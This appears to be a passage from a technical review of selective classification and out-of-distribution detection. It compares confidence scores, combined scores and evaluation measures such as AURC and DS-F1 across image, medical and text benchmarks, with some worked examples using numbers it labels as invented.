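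The third and most important fault is that detection tests can reward a detector regardless of whether the classifier's answer is correct. Suppose a classifier for apes and bears sees a kind of ape that was missing from its training data and correctly answers "ape". A detector that flags the photograph may get credit for spotting an unfamiliar input, even though the user loses a correct answer. The tests also give credit for ranking familiar images above unfamiliar ones when the classifier gets the familiar ones wrong.

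Jaeger and colleagues therefore propose that a confidence score should be high when the answer is right and low when it is wrong, whatever caused the error. An answer to an input from a new class is always wrong, so unfamiliar inputs can be ranked together with ordinary errors. They recommend AURC as the measure because it also reflects a method's effect on accuracy, though it gives a lot of weight to a few confident errors.

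Whether this argument holds depends on what the detector is for. A biologist looking for species missing from the classifier's list needs to distinguish them from badly lit photographs of known species, so an ordinary detection test is the right one for her.

### Softmax confidence against specialised scores

Jaeger and colleagues tested their proposal on wildlife photographs, tissue slides, house numbers, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet photographs sorted into broad classes. They added 15 kinds of image damage at five strengths, unseen varieties of known classes, and new classes. The new classes came from another dataset or from the 40% of classes they left out of training. The table gives AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for three scores on a pre-trained vision transformer.

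| Test | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, familiar images | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100, damaged images | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as new classes | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| CIFAR-100 with house numbers | 456 | 452 | 470 |
| Wildlife, familiar images | 86.1 | 111 | 188 |
| Wildlife with left-out species | 267 | 271 | 360 |

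No specialised method beat softmax confidence across the whole range of inputs. Softmax confidence, either from a single run or averaged over dropout runs, was best or close to best on familiar images and under changed conditions. The specialised detectors did better mainly on new classes.

Jaeger and colleagues write that this advantage disappears when the new classes resemble the familiar ones, except for Mahalanobis distance on house numbers. But in their results, Mahalanobis distance had the best AURC of the nine vision-transformer scores in three of the four tests of this kind, and the worst in the fourth, on wildlife.

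The tests with new classes also mix errors with unfamiliar inputs less than the argument implies. To keep the focus on new classes, Jaeger and colleagues removed the familiar images that the classifier got wrong. These tests therefore measure whether right answers rank above unfamiliar inputs, and separate tests compare the ranking of right answers with that of errors.

Numerical precision could have changed which confidence score performed better. With 32-bit numbers, a confidence of 0.99999999 rounds to exactly 1, so all such predictions tie. In the vision transformer for CIFAR-10, this happened to 82% of predictions and lowered error AUROC from 94.9% to 85.9%. With 64-bit numbers, softmax confidence had an AURC of 0.95 in the units of the table, better than the maximum logit's 1.27, but 32-bit rounding would have raised it to 3.48. Studies that reported poor results for softmax confidence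 on very confident networks may have been measuring the effect of this rounding.

The survey of 56 ResNet-50s supports the finding on softmax confidence. In that survey, GRAM's advantage in detecting unfamiliar images came entirely from errors on familiar images, which a joint system should reject anyway. On average over those networks and image sets, softmax confidence would therefore be the better single score for the joint task, however many unfamiliar images the test contained.

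### Combining two scores into one

Softmax confidence can still be the same for a correct answer and an unfamiliar input. Suppose the classifier correctly labels the half-hidden animal a cat with a confidence of 0.6, and labels a car a horse with the same confidence. The system should accept the first answer and reject the second, but any threshold on this score accepts both or rejects both. A lower threshold keeps more correct answers but also accepts more cars, so a second source of information could help.

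Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, add that information in a way that mostly preserves the ranking of errors. Their method is called SIRC, for softmax information retaining combination. With a softmax confidence $s$ and a second score $t$ that tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs, the combined score is

$$-(1-s)\left(1 + e^{-b(t-a)}\right)$$

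The second score could be the total size of the features, for instance. The constant $a$ is three standard deviations below the average of $t$ on familiar data, and $b$ is one divided by that standard deviation. For nearly all familiar inputs, $t$ is well above $a$, so the second factor is close to 1 and the ranking by softmax confidence hardly changes. As $t$ falls far below $a$, the factor grows quickly.

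The table applies this to the three photographs from the beginning. The second scores are invented.

| Photograph | Softmax confidence | Second score, in standard deviations from the average | Second factor | SIRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | 0.992 | 0 | 1.05 | −0.008 |
| Half-hidden animal | 0.596 | 0 | 1.05 | −0.42 |
| Car | 0.976 | −6 | 21.1 | −0.52 |

The car now ranks last. If it were five standard deviations below the average instead of six, it would score −0.21 and again rank above the half-hidden animal. If the classifier gave the car a confidence of exactly 1, the combined score would be 0, the highest possible, regardless of the second score.

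Xia and Bouganis obtained their main results with a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. Across many unfamiliar datasets and several convolutional networks, SIRC matched or beat softmax confidence at rejecting errors and unfamiliar inputs together, which existing detectors did not do consistently. In a later version of the work, they found that a second score could help on one unfamiliar dataset but not on another, so they combined several. Franc and colleagues call SIRC a heuristic. The best joint rule adds a multiple of the density ratio to the chance of error, while SIRC multiplies two quantities and doesn't account for how common unfamiliar inputs are.

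Adding a second score without protecting the softmax ranking can do harm, as Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, found with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. He compared softmax confidence, entropy and the distance from an input's features to the centre of the predicted class, and fitted a logistic regression to combine all three into a predicted chance of error. On 10,000 familiar test images:

| Score | Error AUROC (%) | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted answers | Coverage with a certified error rate of 5% (%) |
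|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 92.3 | 8 | 84.8 |
| Entropy | 92.3 | 8 | 84.8 |
| Distance | 82.2 | 48 | 62.0 |
| All three | 88.1 | 34 | 80.6 |

The last column shows results for a threshold chosen on 1,000 labelled images, using an upper bound on the error rate like the one in Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm. With only 250 labelled images, no threshold on distance or the three-way combination could be certified at a 5% error rate, while entropy allowed 71% coverage. The three-way combination had a lower calibration error than the combination of softmax confidence and entropy (1.9% against 2.6%), even though it ranked errors much worse.

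Gogulapati trained one network with one random seed and used a very simple distance. *ShiftGuard* does not include tests on unfamiliar or damaged images, where distance might have helped, so the result shows the drawback of adding it but not the possible benefit.

### An extra class for unfamiliar inputs

Another option is to run the detector first, reject any input whose detection score is beyond a threshold, and report the classifier's ordinary probabilities for the rest. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, object that this makes every rejection absolute. If the detector is slightly wrong about an easy photograph of a dog, the system rejects the photograph even though the classifier is nearly certain it shows a dog. The resulting confidences are also badly calibrated, because the system treats each input as either certainly familiar or certainly unfamiliar.

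They propose treating "unfamiliar" as one more class with its own logit:

1. Compute the detection score for held-out familiar inputs and find the 5% that look most unusual.
2. Relabel those inputs as "unfamiliar".
3. Fit a function that turns the detection score into a logit, choosing the one with the lowest log loss on the relabelled data.
4. For a new input, apply softmax to the ordinary logits and the extra one together.

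The car's logits were −1, 0 and 4, which gave "horse" a confidence of 0.976. Adding its detection score as an extra logit of 7 would lower the probability of "horse" to 0.05 and give "unfamiliar" 0.95. For the half-hidden animal, an extra logit of 2 would get a probability of 0.01. Both sources of doubt then affect a single set of probabilities, which a tester can check for calibration on familiar and unfamiliar inputs together.

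Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz report better results than the two-step rule on several ImageNet benchmarks. However, the fitting uses only familiar data, and the 5% is a convention. The probability of "unfamiliar" can be right only if unusual familiar images represent new classes well and are about as common as new classes will be when the classifier is used.

### Two thresholds

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, use one score to detect unfamiliar inputs and another to detect errors. The system accepts an answer only if each score passes its own threshold. In the paper's tests, the error score is softmax confidence. They also propose two measures for evaluating such a system.

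DS-F1 (DS stands for double scoring) combines precision, the share of accepted inputs that are familiar and correctly classified, with recall, the share of all familiar inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly. It is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

$$\text{F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{accepted right answers}}{\text{accepted inputs} + \text{familiar inputs}}$$

and DS-F1 is the highest value that any pair of thresholds achieves.

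If we add two cars, with confidences of 0.98 and 0.88, to the ten predictions used earlier, seven of which were right, the best threshold for softmax confidence alone is 0.55. It accepts the seven right answers, two errors and both cars, so F1 is 14/(11 + 10), or 0.67. A second score that rejected both cars without rejecting any familiar input would raise this to 14/(9 + 10), or 0.74. Even a system that accepted only the seven right answers would reach just 0.82, because recall also counts the three familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong. DS-F1 therefore depends on accuracy as well as on the scores.

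DS-AURC extends the risk-coverage curve to two thresholds. Coverage here means the share of familiar inputs accepted, and risk is the share of accepted inputs that are misclassified or unfamiliar. Many pairs of thresholds give the same coverage, so DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest risk at each coverage level.

Li and colleagues introduce the measures with two ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100, one in the ordinary way and one with CutMix. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate and better at detecting handwritten digits as unfamiliar, but it had a worse AURC on familiar images. Neither result alone is enough to choose between them. For detection, they used KL matching, which compares an input's class probabilities with the typical probabilities for each class. When they used this score together with softmax confidence, both joint measures favoured the network trained in the ordinary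 way.

That verdict doesn't hold for every detection score. Averaged over four far datasets, the results were:

| Detection score | DS-AURC, ordinary training | DS-AURC, CutMix | DS-F1, ordinary training (%) | DS-F1, CutMix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL matching | 0.351 | 0.391 | 57.1 | 55.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.335 | 0.312 | 58.3 | 59.8 |

With the nearest-neighbour score, CutMix was better on both measures. A joint measure gives one number for a training method and the choice of scores together, so it can't rank two training methods in general.

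### How much a second score helps

A second score helped much more with far inputs than with near ones. The table compares softmax confidence alone with the best second score for each column. The models are a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 and a vision transformer for ImageNet.

| Data and scores | DS-AURC, near | DS-AURC, far | DS-F1, near (%) | DS-F1, far (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, softmax alone | 0.202 | 0.368 | 67.4 | 57.0 |
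| CIFAR-100, best second score | 0.196 | 0.313 | 67.7 | 59.2 |
| ImageNet, softmax alone | 0.241 | 0.098 | 70.6 | 79.1 |
| ImageNet, best second score | 0.226 | 0.077 | 70.7 | 79.6 |

On far inputs, the best second score lowered DS-AURC by 15% for CIFAR-100 and 21% for ImageNet. On near inputs, the reductions were 3% and 6%, and DS-F1 hardly changed.

A score that performs poorly alone can still be the best one to combine with softmax confidence. On CIFAR-100, GRAM alone had the worst AURC of all the scores, but as a second score it gave the best DS-AURC on far inputs. Softmax confidence can reject the misclassified images, so GRAM only needs to reject the unfamiliar ones.

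In double scoring, the best pair of thresholds can never do worse than the best single threshold, because setting one threshold so low that every input passes turns the pair back into a single score. Li and colleagues describe double scoring as consistently better than single scoring, which follows from the definitions, so only the size of the improvement is informative. Even a second score made of random numbers could bring a small gain, since searching through many pairs on the test set will find some that happen to fit it.

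The measures also assume that someone picks the thresholds with the test labels in hand. DS-F1 is therefore an upper bound on what a user could achieve, and DS-AURC is too low for the same reason. Li and colleagues show how large the gap can be. They chose thresholds on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data and then tested them with handwritten digits instead. The detection score was ReAct, which caps unusually large feature values before computing the logits. The F1 scores, in percent, were:

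| Scores used | Thresholds chosen beforehand | Best thresholds on the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

With thresholds chosen beforehand, using both scores still improved on ReAct alone by 1.1 points. But choosing the thresholds without the digits worsened the pair's result by 5.9 points. The best softmax threshold moved from 0.93 to 0.37, so a user who didn't know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect could not have found it.

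On CIFAR-100, better training lowered DS-AURC on near inputs more than adding any second score did. SURE+, a training recipe from the same paper, combines two ways of altering images with a search for flat minima and an average of the network's weights over training. It raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7% and, with softmax confidence alone, lowered DS-AURC from 0.202 to 0.173 on near inputs and from 0.368 to 0.314 on far ones. The higher accuracy must account for part of the improvement. On ImageNet, with a larger vision transformer than the one in the table, SURE+ with softmax confidence alone lowered DS-AURC on near inputs from 0.168 to 0.156, less than adding ReAct to the ordinarily trained network, which lowered it to 0.146.

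Its predecessor, SURE, was designed to rank errors on familiar data. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 80.6%, but, again with softmax confidence alone, it improved DS-AURC only slightly when the test included near inputs (0.199) and made it worse when the test included far ones (0.393).

### Can one estimate serve several tasks?

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared how well the same methods did on different tasks. They trained ImageNet ResNet-50s with 18 methods, including ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and Mahalanobis distance, and tried up to 14 ways of turning each method's output into one number. For detection they used moderately damaged ImageNet images as the unfamiliar inputs, so the classes stayed the same. The correlations with detection AUROC were:

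| Measure on familiar data | Correlation with detection AUROC |
|---|---|
| Calibration (ECE with the sign reversed) | 0.24 |
| Accuracy | −0.14 |
| Error AUROC | −0.25 |
| Average accuracy over all coverages | −0.27 |

None of these correlations is strong, and methods that ranked errors better tended to be slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Calibration and error AUROC were almost unrelated (0.09). Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that no single uncertainty estimate suits every task.

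The survey of 525 ImageNet classifiers found a correlation of 0.43 between error AUROC and detection, but it varied the network, kept the score fixed and tested detection on new classes. Mucsányi and colleagues varied the method and the score on one architecture. Their negative correlation fits the earlier comparisons of scores on a fixed network, where the better detector was often worse at ranking errors. Part of the negative correlation may come from Mahalanobis distance, which was the best detector but could hardly rank errors. They had fitted it to images with exactly this level of damage, and its lead disappeared at the next damage level.

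Jaeger's objection also applies to this detection test. The damage lowered accuracy by 27%, so the classifier still got many of the damaged images right, and a detector gained credit for flagging those too.

Some methods produce two uncertainty estimates, one for ambiguous inputs and one for gaps in the network's knowledge. On ImageNet, the two estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for all twelve methods of this kind, so the second one added little. An ordinary network's uncertainty and Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of only 0.15, which makes them a more promising pair for a system with two thresholds.

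Mucsányi and colleagues repeated their experiments on CIFAR-10. The rank correlation between the methods' results on the two datasets was below 0.5 on nine of thirteen tasks, which is a reason for caution about *ShiftGuard* and the CIFAR-100 results for double scoring.

### How the share of unfamiliar inputs changes the ranking

In a joint test, the best method can depend on what share of the inputs the tester makes unfamiliar. Xia and Bouganis found that the relative performance of methods varied with this share, the type of unfamiliar data and the penalty for accepting it.

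The effect is easy to calculate for a joint AUROC, the chance that a right answer scores above a randomly chosen failure of either kind. Let a share $\pi$ of all inputs be unfamiliar and let $a$ be the accuracy on the rest. Then

$$\text{joint AUROC} = w\,A_{\text{err}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{new}}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi)(1-a)}{(1-\pi)(1-a)+\pi}$$

Here $A_{\text{err}}$ is the error AUROC, $A_{\text{new}}$ is the chance that a right answer scores above an unfamiliar input, and $w$ is the share of failures that are ordinary errors. The table compares two invented scores for a classifier with 80% accuracy. The softmax score has $A_{\text{err}} = 0.88$ and $A_{\text{new}} = 0.85$, and the distance score has $A_{\text{err}} = 0.75$ and $A_{\text{new}} = 0.95$.

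| Unfamiliar inputs | Ordinary errors among failures | Joint AUROC, softmax | Joint AUROC, distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 64% | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 17% | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Softmax is the better score until about 21% of inputs are unfamiliar. If the classifier were 95% accurate, there would be fewer ordinary errors to catch, and distance would become the better score at about 6%. Distance would do better in both cases on a benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, although softmax would serve a user who rarely encounters unfamiliar inputs better.

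The share of unfamiliar inputs also affects how hard a test looks. For the CIFAR-100 vision transformer of Jaeger and colleagues, softmax confidence had an AURC of 0.456 with house numbers and a better 0.238 with CIFAR-10. The standard test set of house numbers has 26,032 images, compared with 10,000 for CIFAR-10. If they used both sets in full, even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of 0.389 with house numbers and 0.169 with CIFAR-10. Softmax confidence would then be about 0.07 above the minimum in both cases, and nearly all of the difference would come from the number of images.

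The same problem affects Li and colleagues' comparisons between near and far inputs. On ImageNet, one of the near datasets has 49,000 images, about as many as the familiar test set. A larger unfamiliar set raises DS-AURC even if its images are no harder to reject.

A tester who doesn't know the share in advance can report the accuracy, $A_{\text{err}}$ and $A_{\text{new}}$ separately, so that readers can work out the joint AUROC for whatever share they expect. Readers can't do this from a single DS-F1 or DS-AURC, because the best thresholds also change with the share.

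## Tests in medicine and text

Most of the networks compared so far classify everyday photographs, where a mistake harms nobody. People who need a classifier to abstain are more likely to work with scans, patient records or documents. Some of the classes they care about are rare, and missing one can do far more harm than a false alarm. Their inputs often change because they come from another hospital or website, not because new classes appear, and they have few confirmed examples of anything truly new. The studies below are all retrospective, meaning that researchers ran classifiers on stored data with known answers, not on cases awaiting a decision.

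### Ranking errors in medical images

In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) compared nine confidence scores on six datasets. The last column gives the accuracy of a single ResNet, except for the two yes-or-no tasks, where it gives the disease AUROC. This is the chance that the model assigns a higher probability of disease to a patient who has it than to one who doesn't.

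| Images | Classes | Test images | Accuracy or disease AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 9 | over 5,000 | 83.8 |
| Kidney cells | 8 | over 5,000 | 66.3 |
| Abdominal CT slices | 11 | over 5,000 | 90.2 |
| Breast ultrasound | 3 | about 160 | 74.0 |
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia | 2 | about 5,300 | 87.1 |
| Retinal photographs, diabetic damage | 2 | 42,670 | 89.9 |

The scores included softmax confidence, Monte Carlo dropout, ConfidNet, ensembles and several distances in feature space. None of them consistently ranked errors better than softmax confidence, which matches the results on photographs. Error AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset, but at a threshold that flagged 20% of correct predictions, the share of missed errors was still very high on most of them.

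Ensembles were more accurate than single networks on all six datasets, but their error AUROC was not consistently better. This is consistent with the earlier finding that ensembles help with abstention, because higher accuracy alone lowers selective risk.

Bernhardt and colleagues also conclude that better calibration or better detection of unfamiliar inputs doesn't necessarily bring better error ranking. Their evidence is indirect, because they measured neither calibration nor detection on the medical images and relied on earlier papers that had shown these methods to be good at both. The methods may not have had those advantages on medical images.

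### New hospitals and new subtypes

A scan from another hospital usually shows a known disease, so the classifier can still be right about it. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, tested this kind of change by pooling public datasets and keeping some sites or disease subtypes out of training. As Jaeger and colleagues had proposed, they used AURC to evaluate the classifier and its confidence score together. The table gives the AURC of softmax confidence, in percent.

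| Images | Familiar | Damaged | New site or batch | New subtype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 | not tested |
| Skin lesions | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 49.3 |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3 | 55.6 | 32.4 | not tested |
| Lung nodules | 6.7 | 8.2 | not tested | 12.1 |

The skin classifier only had to tell benign lesions from malignant ones, and the new subtypes belonged to the same two classes. Its AURC still rose from 0.5% to 49.3%, so averaged over all thresholds, about half of the accepted answers were wrong, as they would be with guessing. Its low AURC on familiar lesions did not predict this. Part of each increase in the table comes from lower accuracy, so the table doesn't show how much the ranking itself worsened.

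The best score also depended on the site. One method that learns its own confidence score beat all the others on skin images from a New York hospital, but not on images from a hospital in Barcelona. On chest X-rays, Monte Carlo dropout helped on brightened images and hurt on darkened ones. A hospital therefore can't safely choose a score based on a test done at another hospital.

Calibration may carry over to new datasets just as poorly, but there is less evidence about it. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) notes that most studies of medical calibration use only one dataset.

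### Rare conditions

In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested separate yes-or-no predictions for 25 conditions in intensive-care patients. They trained on 7,841 cases and repeated each run with five random seeds. Their main model, MedFuse, combines a network for patient records with a ResNet for chest X-rays. For each condition, they withheld more and more predictions, starting with those of highest entropy, and computed the AUROC for predicting that condition among the remaining patients. They argue that this AUROC should rise if abstaining works.

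For many conditions it fell. The table shows some of the results for MedFuse. The fourth column is the calibration error computed only on patients who have the condition.

| Condition | Share of patients (%) | ECE, all patients (%) | ECE, patients with the condition (%) | Disease AUROC, everyone answered | Disease AUROC, averaged over coverages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 31.0 | 3.5 | 22.4 | 0.776 | 0.835 |
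| Chronic kidney disease | 23.3 | 2.3 | 40.7 | 0.770 | 0.787 |
| Heart conduction disorders | 10.8 | 2.3 | 41.6 | 0.824 | 0.826 |
| Diabetes with complications | 11.8 | 1.2 | 47.1 | 0.855 | 0.676 |
| Stroke and similar | 8.0 | 0.9 | 50.6 | 0.856 | 0.560 |

Across the 25 conditions, higher calibration error on patients with the condition was associated with smaller or negative gains from abstaining. The same pattern appeared in two other models that combine records and X-rays. Ordinary ECE did not identify the conditions where abstaining reduced performance, and in the table it is lowest for the two where abstaining reduced it most.

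Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the failure to miscalibration, but class imbalance can produce the whole pattern in a perfectly calibrated classifier. Suppose 80 of 1,000 patients have a condition. The classifier gives 700 patients a probability of 2%, and 14 of them have the condition. It gives 200 patients 10%, and 20 of them have it. It gives the other 100 patients 46%, and 46 of them have it. Every probability is below one half, so the classifier predicts "no" for every patient, and its confidence is lowest for the last group.

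| Patients answered | Wrong answers (%) | Patients with the condition | Disease AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 80 | 0.83 |
| 900 | 3.8 | 34 | 0.69 |
| 700 | 2.0 | 14 | 0.50 |

Abstaining lowers the error rate, but it also lowers the AUROC for detecting the disease, even though the ECE is zero. The AUROC falls because the model is least certain about patients who look ill, so it abstains on them first, and the few remaining patients with the condition look like those without it.

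The ECE restricted to patients with the condition is 71% in this example, because every "no" is wrong for them, however well calibrated the classifier is. Calibration compares confidence with accuracy among patients given the same probability, and separating patients by their true condition invalidates that comparison. The study's figures fit this explanation. Heart attacks occurred in 8.6% of the training patients. A calibrated classifier that gave everyone a probability of 8.6% would have an error of 91% on patients with a heart attack and 9% on the rest. The model that used only patient records had errors of 88% and 8%, so it was hardly miscalibrated but could barely tell who had had a heart attack.

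Rarity alone doesn't cause the problem. Abstaining lowered the disease AUROC for conduction disorders from 0.627 to 0.558 when the model used only records, but left it at about 0.82 when the model also used X-rays. The X-rays presumably let the model confidently predict the disorder in many of the patients who had it, so those patients remained among the accepted cases.

Temperature scaling left the average over all conditions at 0.705, as it must for yes-or-no predictions. Giving rare positive cases more weight in training raised the average to 0.764 but worsened ordinary ECE from 2.1% to 4.9%. Lechuga López and colleagues consider the gains small and rarely significant for individual conditions.

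Abstention can also still be useful when the disease AUROC falls. In the example, referring the 100 least certain patients to a doctor finds 46 of the 80 who are ill. The system wrongly clears the other 34, and how serious that is depends on how much harm a missed case causes.

### When one error costs more than another

Chow's rule assumes that all errors cost the same. Suppose instead that a false alarm costs 1, a missed disease costs $w$ and a referral costs $d$. If the probability of disease is $p$, answering "healthy" costs $pw$ on average and answering "ill" costs $1-p$. The classifier should therefore answer

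$$\text{"healthy" if } p < \frac{d}{w}, \qquad \text{"ill" if } p > 1-d$$

and refer the patient otherwise. With $w = 10$ and $d = 0.25$, it should clear only patients whose probability is below 2.5%, but it can call anyone above 75% ill. A patient with a 5% probability then goes to a doctor, although the softmax confidence in "healthy" is 0.95, while a patient with an 80% probability gets an answer at a confidence of 0.80. No single threshold on softmax confidence can do this. Good ranking is no longer sufficient, and the operator needs either calibrated probabilities or enough labelled cases to set two thresholds.

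*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) shows how much the penalties assigned to different outcomes can matter. The study used 917 public images of single cells from Pap smears, which screen for cervical cancer; 675 of the cells were abnormal. It compared a small vision transformer with an ensemble of that network and one other, splitting the images into five parts and testing on each in turn. Confidence was the largest predicted probability after temperature scaling.

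| | One network | Ensemble of two |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 96.6 | 97.3 |
| ECE (%) | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| AURC | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| Coverage before the first error (%) | 18.3 | 72.8 |
| Abnormal cells missed | 10 | 14 |
| Normal cells called abnormal | 21 | 11 |

Albzour and Lam conclude that the ensemble improved the ranking but worsened calibration. The evidence for the improved ranking is stronger. AURC was lower in all five parts, and it halved while the number of errors fell by only a fifth, so better accuracy is unlikely to explain the drop. However, a few images strongly affect AURC. When all 917 predictions are pooled, the single network's most confident error adds about 0.0018 to its AURC, roughly a third of the gap between the two systems.

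The difference in ECE is less than one percentage point, measured on about 183 images at a time with 15 bins. Simulations by Roelofs and colleagues suggest that a test on so few images can detect only far larger errors. The difference could still be real, because averaging two calibrated networks that sometimes disagree tends to make the result underconfident. Albzour and Lam scaled each network before averaging. Fitting one temperature to the average instead would probably have removed much of the extra error.

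AURC counts missed abnormal cells and false alarms equally, so the ensemble's better AURC doesn't show that it misses more abnormal cells. If every cell gets an answer, the single network is better when a missed abnormal cell is more than 2.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. That threshold depends on the dataset, which has almost three abnormal cells for every normal one. If only 5% of cells were abnormal and the error rates for each class stayed the same, a missed cell would have to be more than about 130 times as harmful. Both figures are very uncertain because there were so few errors, but AURC alone clearly isn't enough to choose between the systems.

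### Text classifiers before large language models

In text, new sources are also more common than new classes. Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, tested BERT, a language model from 2018, on 17 datasets. Two of their three tasks have fixed answers. In inference, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In duplicate detection, it decides whether two sentences mean the same. They tested each classifier on familiar text, on text from other datasets, and on adversarial examples, which other researchers had written to expose shortcuts. Some of the AURCs, in percent:

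| Trained on | Method | Familiar | Other datasets | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (inference) | Softmax confidence | 2.8 | 23.3 | 32.4 |
| SNLI (inference) | Monte Carlo dropout | 2.5 | 23.8 | 32.5 |
| SNLI (inference) | Label smoothing | 2.7 | 22.4 | 31.7 |
| QQP (duplicates) | Softmax confidence | 2.0 | 31.7 | 60.9 |
| QQP (duplicates) | Monte Carlo dropout | 1.8 | 23.6 | 62.5 |
| QQP (duplicates) | Label smoothing | 2.1 | 27.9 | 61.9 |

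As with images, no method consistently beat softmax confidence. For all five training sets with fixed answers, Monte Carlo dropout improved AURC on familiar text but worsened it on adversarial text. Anyone who chose a method by its results on familiar text would have chosen the wrong one for adversarial text.

The adversarial duplicates contain pairs such as "flights from Paris to Rome" and "flights from Rome to Paris", which use the same words but differ in meaning. An AURC above 60% on a two-way choice is worse than guessing, so abstaining on low confidence did not protect against errors.

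Label smoothing clearly harmed abstention on ImageNet photographs, but it lowered AURC on familiar text for four of the five training sets. It is hard to say whether text really differs, because accuracy may have improved enough to lower AURC despite a worse confidence ranking, and Varshney and colleagues don't report error AUROC.

Accuracy again varied with the predicted label. On a set of dialogue sentences, BERT was right 94% of the time when it answered "follows" but only 76% when it answered "neither". A second model that took the predicted label into account nearly halved AURC on familiar text, from 7.4% to 3.9%, but on other datasets it lowered AURC only from 53.6% to 52.4%.

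Varshney and colleagues argue that abstaining on all text a detector flags as unfamiliar would be too cautious, because classifiers answer much of the text from new sources correctly. They did not test detection of unfamiliar text.

### Language models with fixed answers

A large language model can act as a classifier by choosing from a list of answers, but its confidence is less clearly defined. Rabanser and Papernot note that researchers haven't agreed on how to turn a model's output probabilities into an abstention score, even when the prompt asks for a class. Small changes to the examples in the prompt can also change the results by more than the effect under study.

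One solution is to score every candidate answer. *MedJev* (2026), a model for medical images and text, does this. Its ECE on 36,286 test examples was 6.2%. It was right on 62% of all examples and on 93% of the most confident 14%. The test examples come from more than one task, so part of this gain may come from accepting mostly examples from the easier tasks.

Another way is to have the model write its confidence as a number. Luo and colleagues trained such models with one of three rewards, which were for right answers alone, for right answers and calibration, or for a good AURC. They trained on questions with open answers, and on questions of this kind the AURC reward gave a better AURC than the calibration reward (0.44 against 0.51) but a worse ECE (0.24 against 0.05).

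They then tested the models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. All three answered between 57% and 59% of the questions correctly, and the aim was to reach 75% by abstaining. They chose a threshold on 1,272 questions and applied it to 1,273 others:

- The model rewarded only for right answers couldn't reach 75% at any threshold. Even when it stated complete certainty, it was right only 67% of the time.
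- The model rewarded for calibration answered 1.4% of the new questions and got 72.2% of those right.
- The model rewarded for AURC answered 3.0% and got 78.9% right.

These percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 18 and 30 out of 38, so the difference could easily be due to chance. For the 38 answers, the kind of upper bound Geifman and El-Yaniv use, with a 5% chance of failure, allows a true error rate as high as 35%, well above the 25% target. A system that passes 97% of the questions to a person also saves very little work.

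*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) gives another reason for caution about such training. It finds that the apparent benefit of teaching language models to abstain comes largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to answer. This objection is weaker for the MedQA test, where the three models were about equally accurate.

### Few confirmed examples of unfamiliar inputs

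Of the studies here, only *MARVEL* (2026) measured both quality on familiar data and detection of unfamiliar inputs. It covers retinal photographs, skin lesions and tissue slides with rare classes, and reports accuracy, calibration, risk-coverage curves and detection. Its curves use equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, so unfamiliar images make up a far larger share than they would in most clinics. The other studies can show whether calibration and ranking go together in medicine and text, but not whether either predicts detection.

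The term "out-of-distribution" can hide this gap. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) uses it for two sets of medical image questions that the model had not trained on. Those sets are harder than the familiar set, so poorer results on them may reflect their difficulty more than their unfamiliarity.

The gap exists partly because confirmed examples are scarce. A hospital might have 20 scans of diseases that its classifier doesn't know. Even if a detector catches all 20, the same kind of bound means that it could still miss up to 14% of such scans. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 scans, with none missed. Researchers therefore usually leave some known diseases out of training and treat those as unfamiliar, but a detector that flags them may still miss a disease that looks like none of them.
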